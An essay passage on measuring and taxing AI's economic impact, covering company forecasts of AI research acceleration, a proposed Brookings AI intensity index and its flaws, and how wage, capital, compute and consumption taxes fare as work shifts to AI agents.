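Using expectations makes sense for safety, because a company can prepare before the acceleration arrives, and an estimate ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 can't show whether the acceleration has passed 2. But an expectation is easier to adjust than a measurement. A company has a reason to forecast slow progress when it faces expensive new safeguards and fast progress when it is selling shares. Outside evaluators with access to internal data could at least check whether the company's private forecasts match its public ones.

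Staff surveys are a poor substitute for such data. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) judged that a survey of model use provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample and question framing. METR also thought Anthropic's argument left out the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI could fully automate research.

### What official statistics could add

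Official surveys mostly measure whether people use AI rather than how much they use it. Brookings reports that about 18 percent of US firms had used AI in the previous two weeks as of December 2025, and that nearly 26 percent of workers used it daily or several times a week. It proposes adding a Generative AI Intensity Index, based on usage that AI providers already meter. Providers would convert text, images and other output into a common unit, the "normalized token equivalent", and report anonymous totals by industry and region. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would set the technical standards, and a task force from several agencies would oversee the work.

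Over the longer term, Brookings recommends that the national accounts show AI chips, data centers and research separately, and record AI services as an input to each industry even when a company produces them for itself. It also proposes adding questions about tasks to labor surveys and measuring the time AI saves at home. These data would be useful however economists classify AI, because statisticians can record the quantities without first deciding whether to call them capital or labor.

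The token index is the weakest part. Models' answers have been getting about 2.2 times as long each year, so the index could more than double in a year even if people asked no more questions. Companies that run open models on their own chips might not appear in it. It would also provide little information about AI research unless providers also had to report their own internal use, which may be the most important use to track for safety.

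Brookings also suggests that if an industry's productivity and AI use rise together, technology is the likely cause. That conclusion is premature because, as Tedeschi found, industries that use a lot of AI were already ahead in productivity before the pandemic. The index would be more convincing as a way to choose which industries to study closely.

### Taxing AI

Governments that rely on taxing wages would lose revenue as work moves to AI. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, conclude that taxes on labor income could not function in Restrepo's long run, where people's share of income approaches zero. They also mention Korinek and Lockwood's analysis of how traditional tax bases may become unmeasurable. According to Project Liberty's *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases “The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2”*, Korinek and Lockwood argue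 that governments should remain able to raise money to help displaced workers and keep essential services running.

Counting AI as labor could lead a finance ministry to overestimate its wage tax revenue. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, labor's share of national income is 57 percent if it includes AI's pay and 45 percent if it doesn't. With a 30 percent wage tax, a ministry using the first figure would expect revenue of 17 percent of national income, but human wages would bring in only 13.5 percent.

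Taxing agents as if they were workers wouldn't replace the lost revenue, because agents cost much less than workers. If an engineer earns $75 for an hour of debugging and pays 30 percent in tax, the government collects $22.50. If an agent does the same work for $5, the same rate brings in $1.50, and the government would need a rate of 450 percent to collect what it did before. The other $70 goes to business owners as profit or to customers as lower prices.

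A tax on capital income can cover profits from AI without anyone having to separate them from other profits, though companies can deduct depreciation on their chips and may move profits abroad. A tax on compute targets AI more directly, but it would also apply to computing for weather forecasting, and AI companies would owe less whenever better algorithms let them do the same work with fewer chips.

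A consumption tax applies when owners or customers spend their gains from AI, so it doesn't depend on whether AI is capital or labor. Owners who reinvest everything would pay little for years. The tax is also designed for human consumers. If agents ever spent money on their own projects, tax authorities would have to decide whether the electricity they bought was a business cost or taxable consumption.
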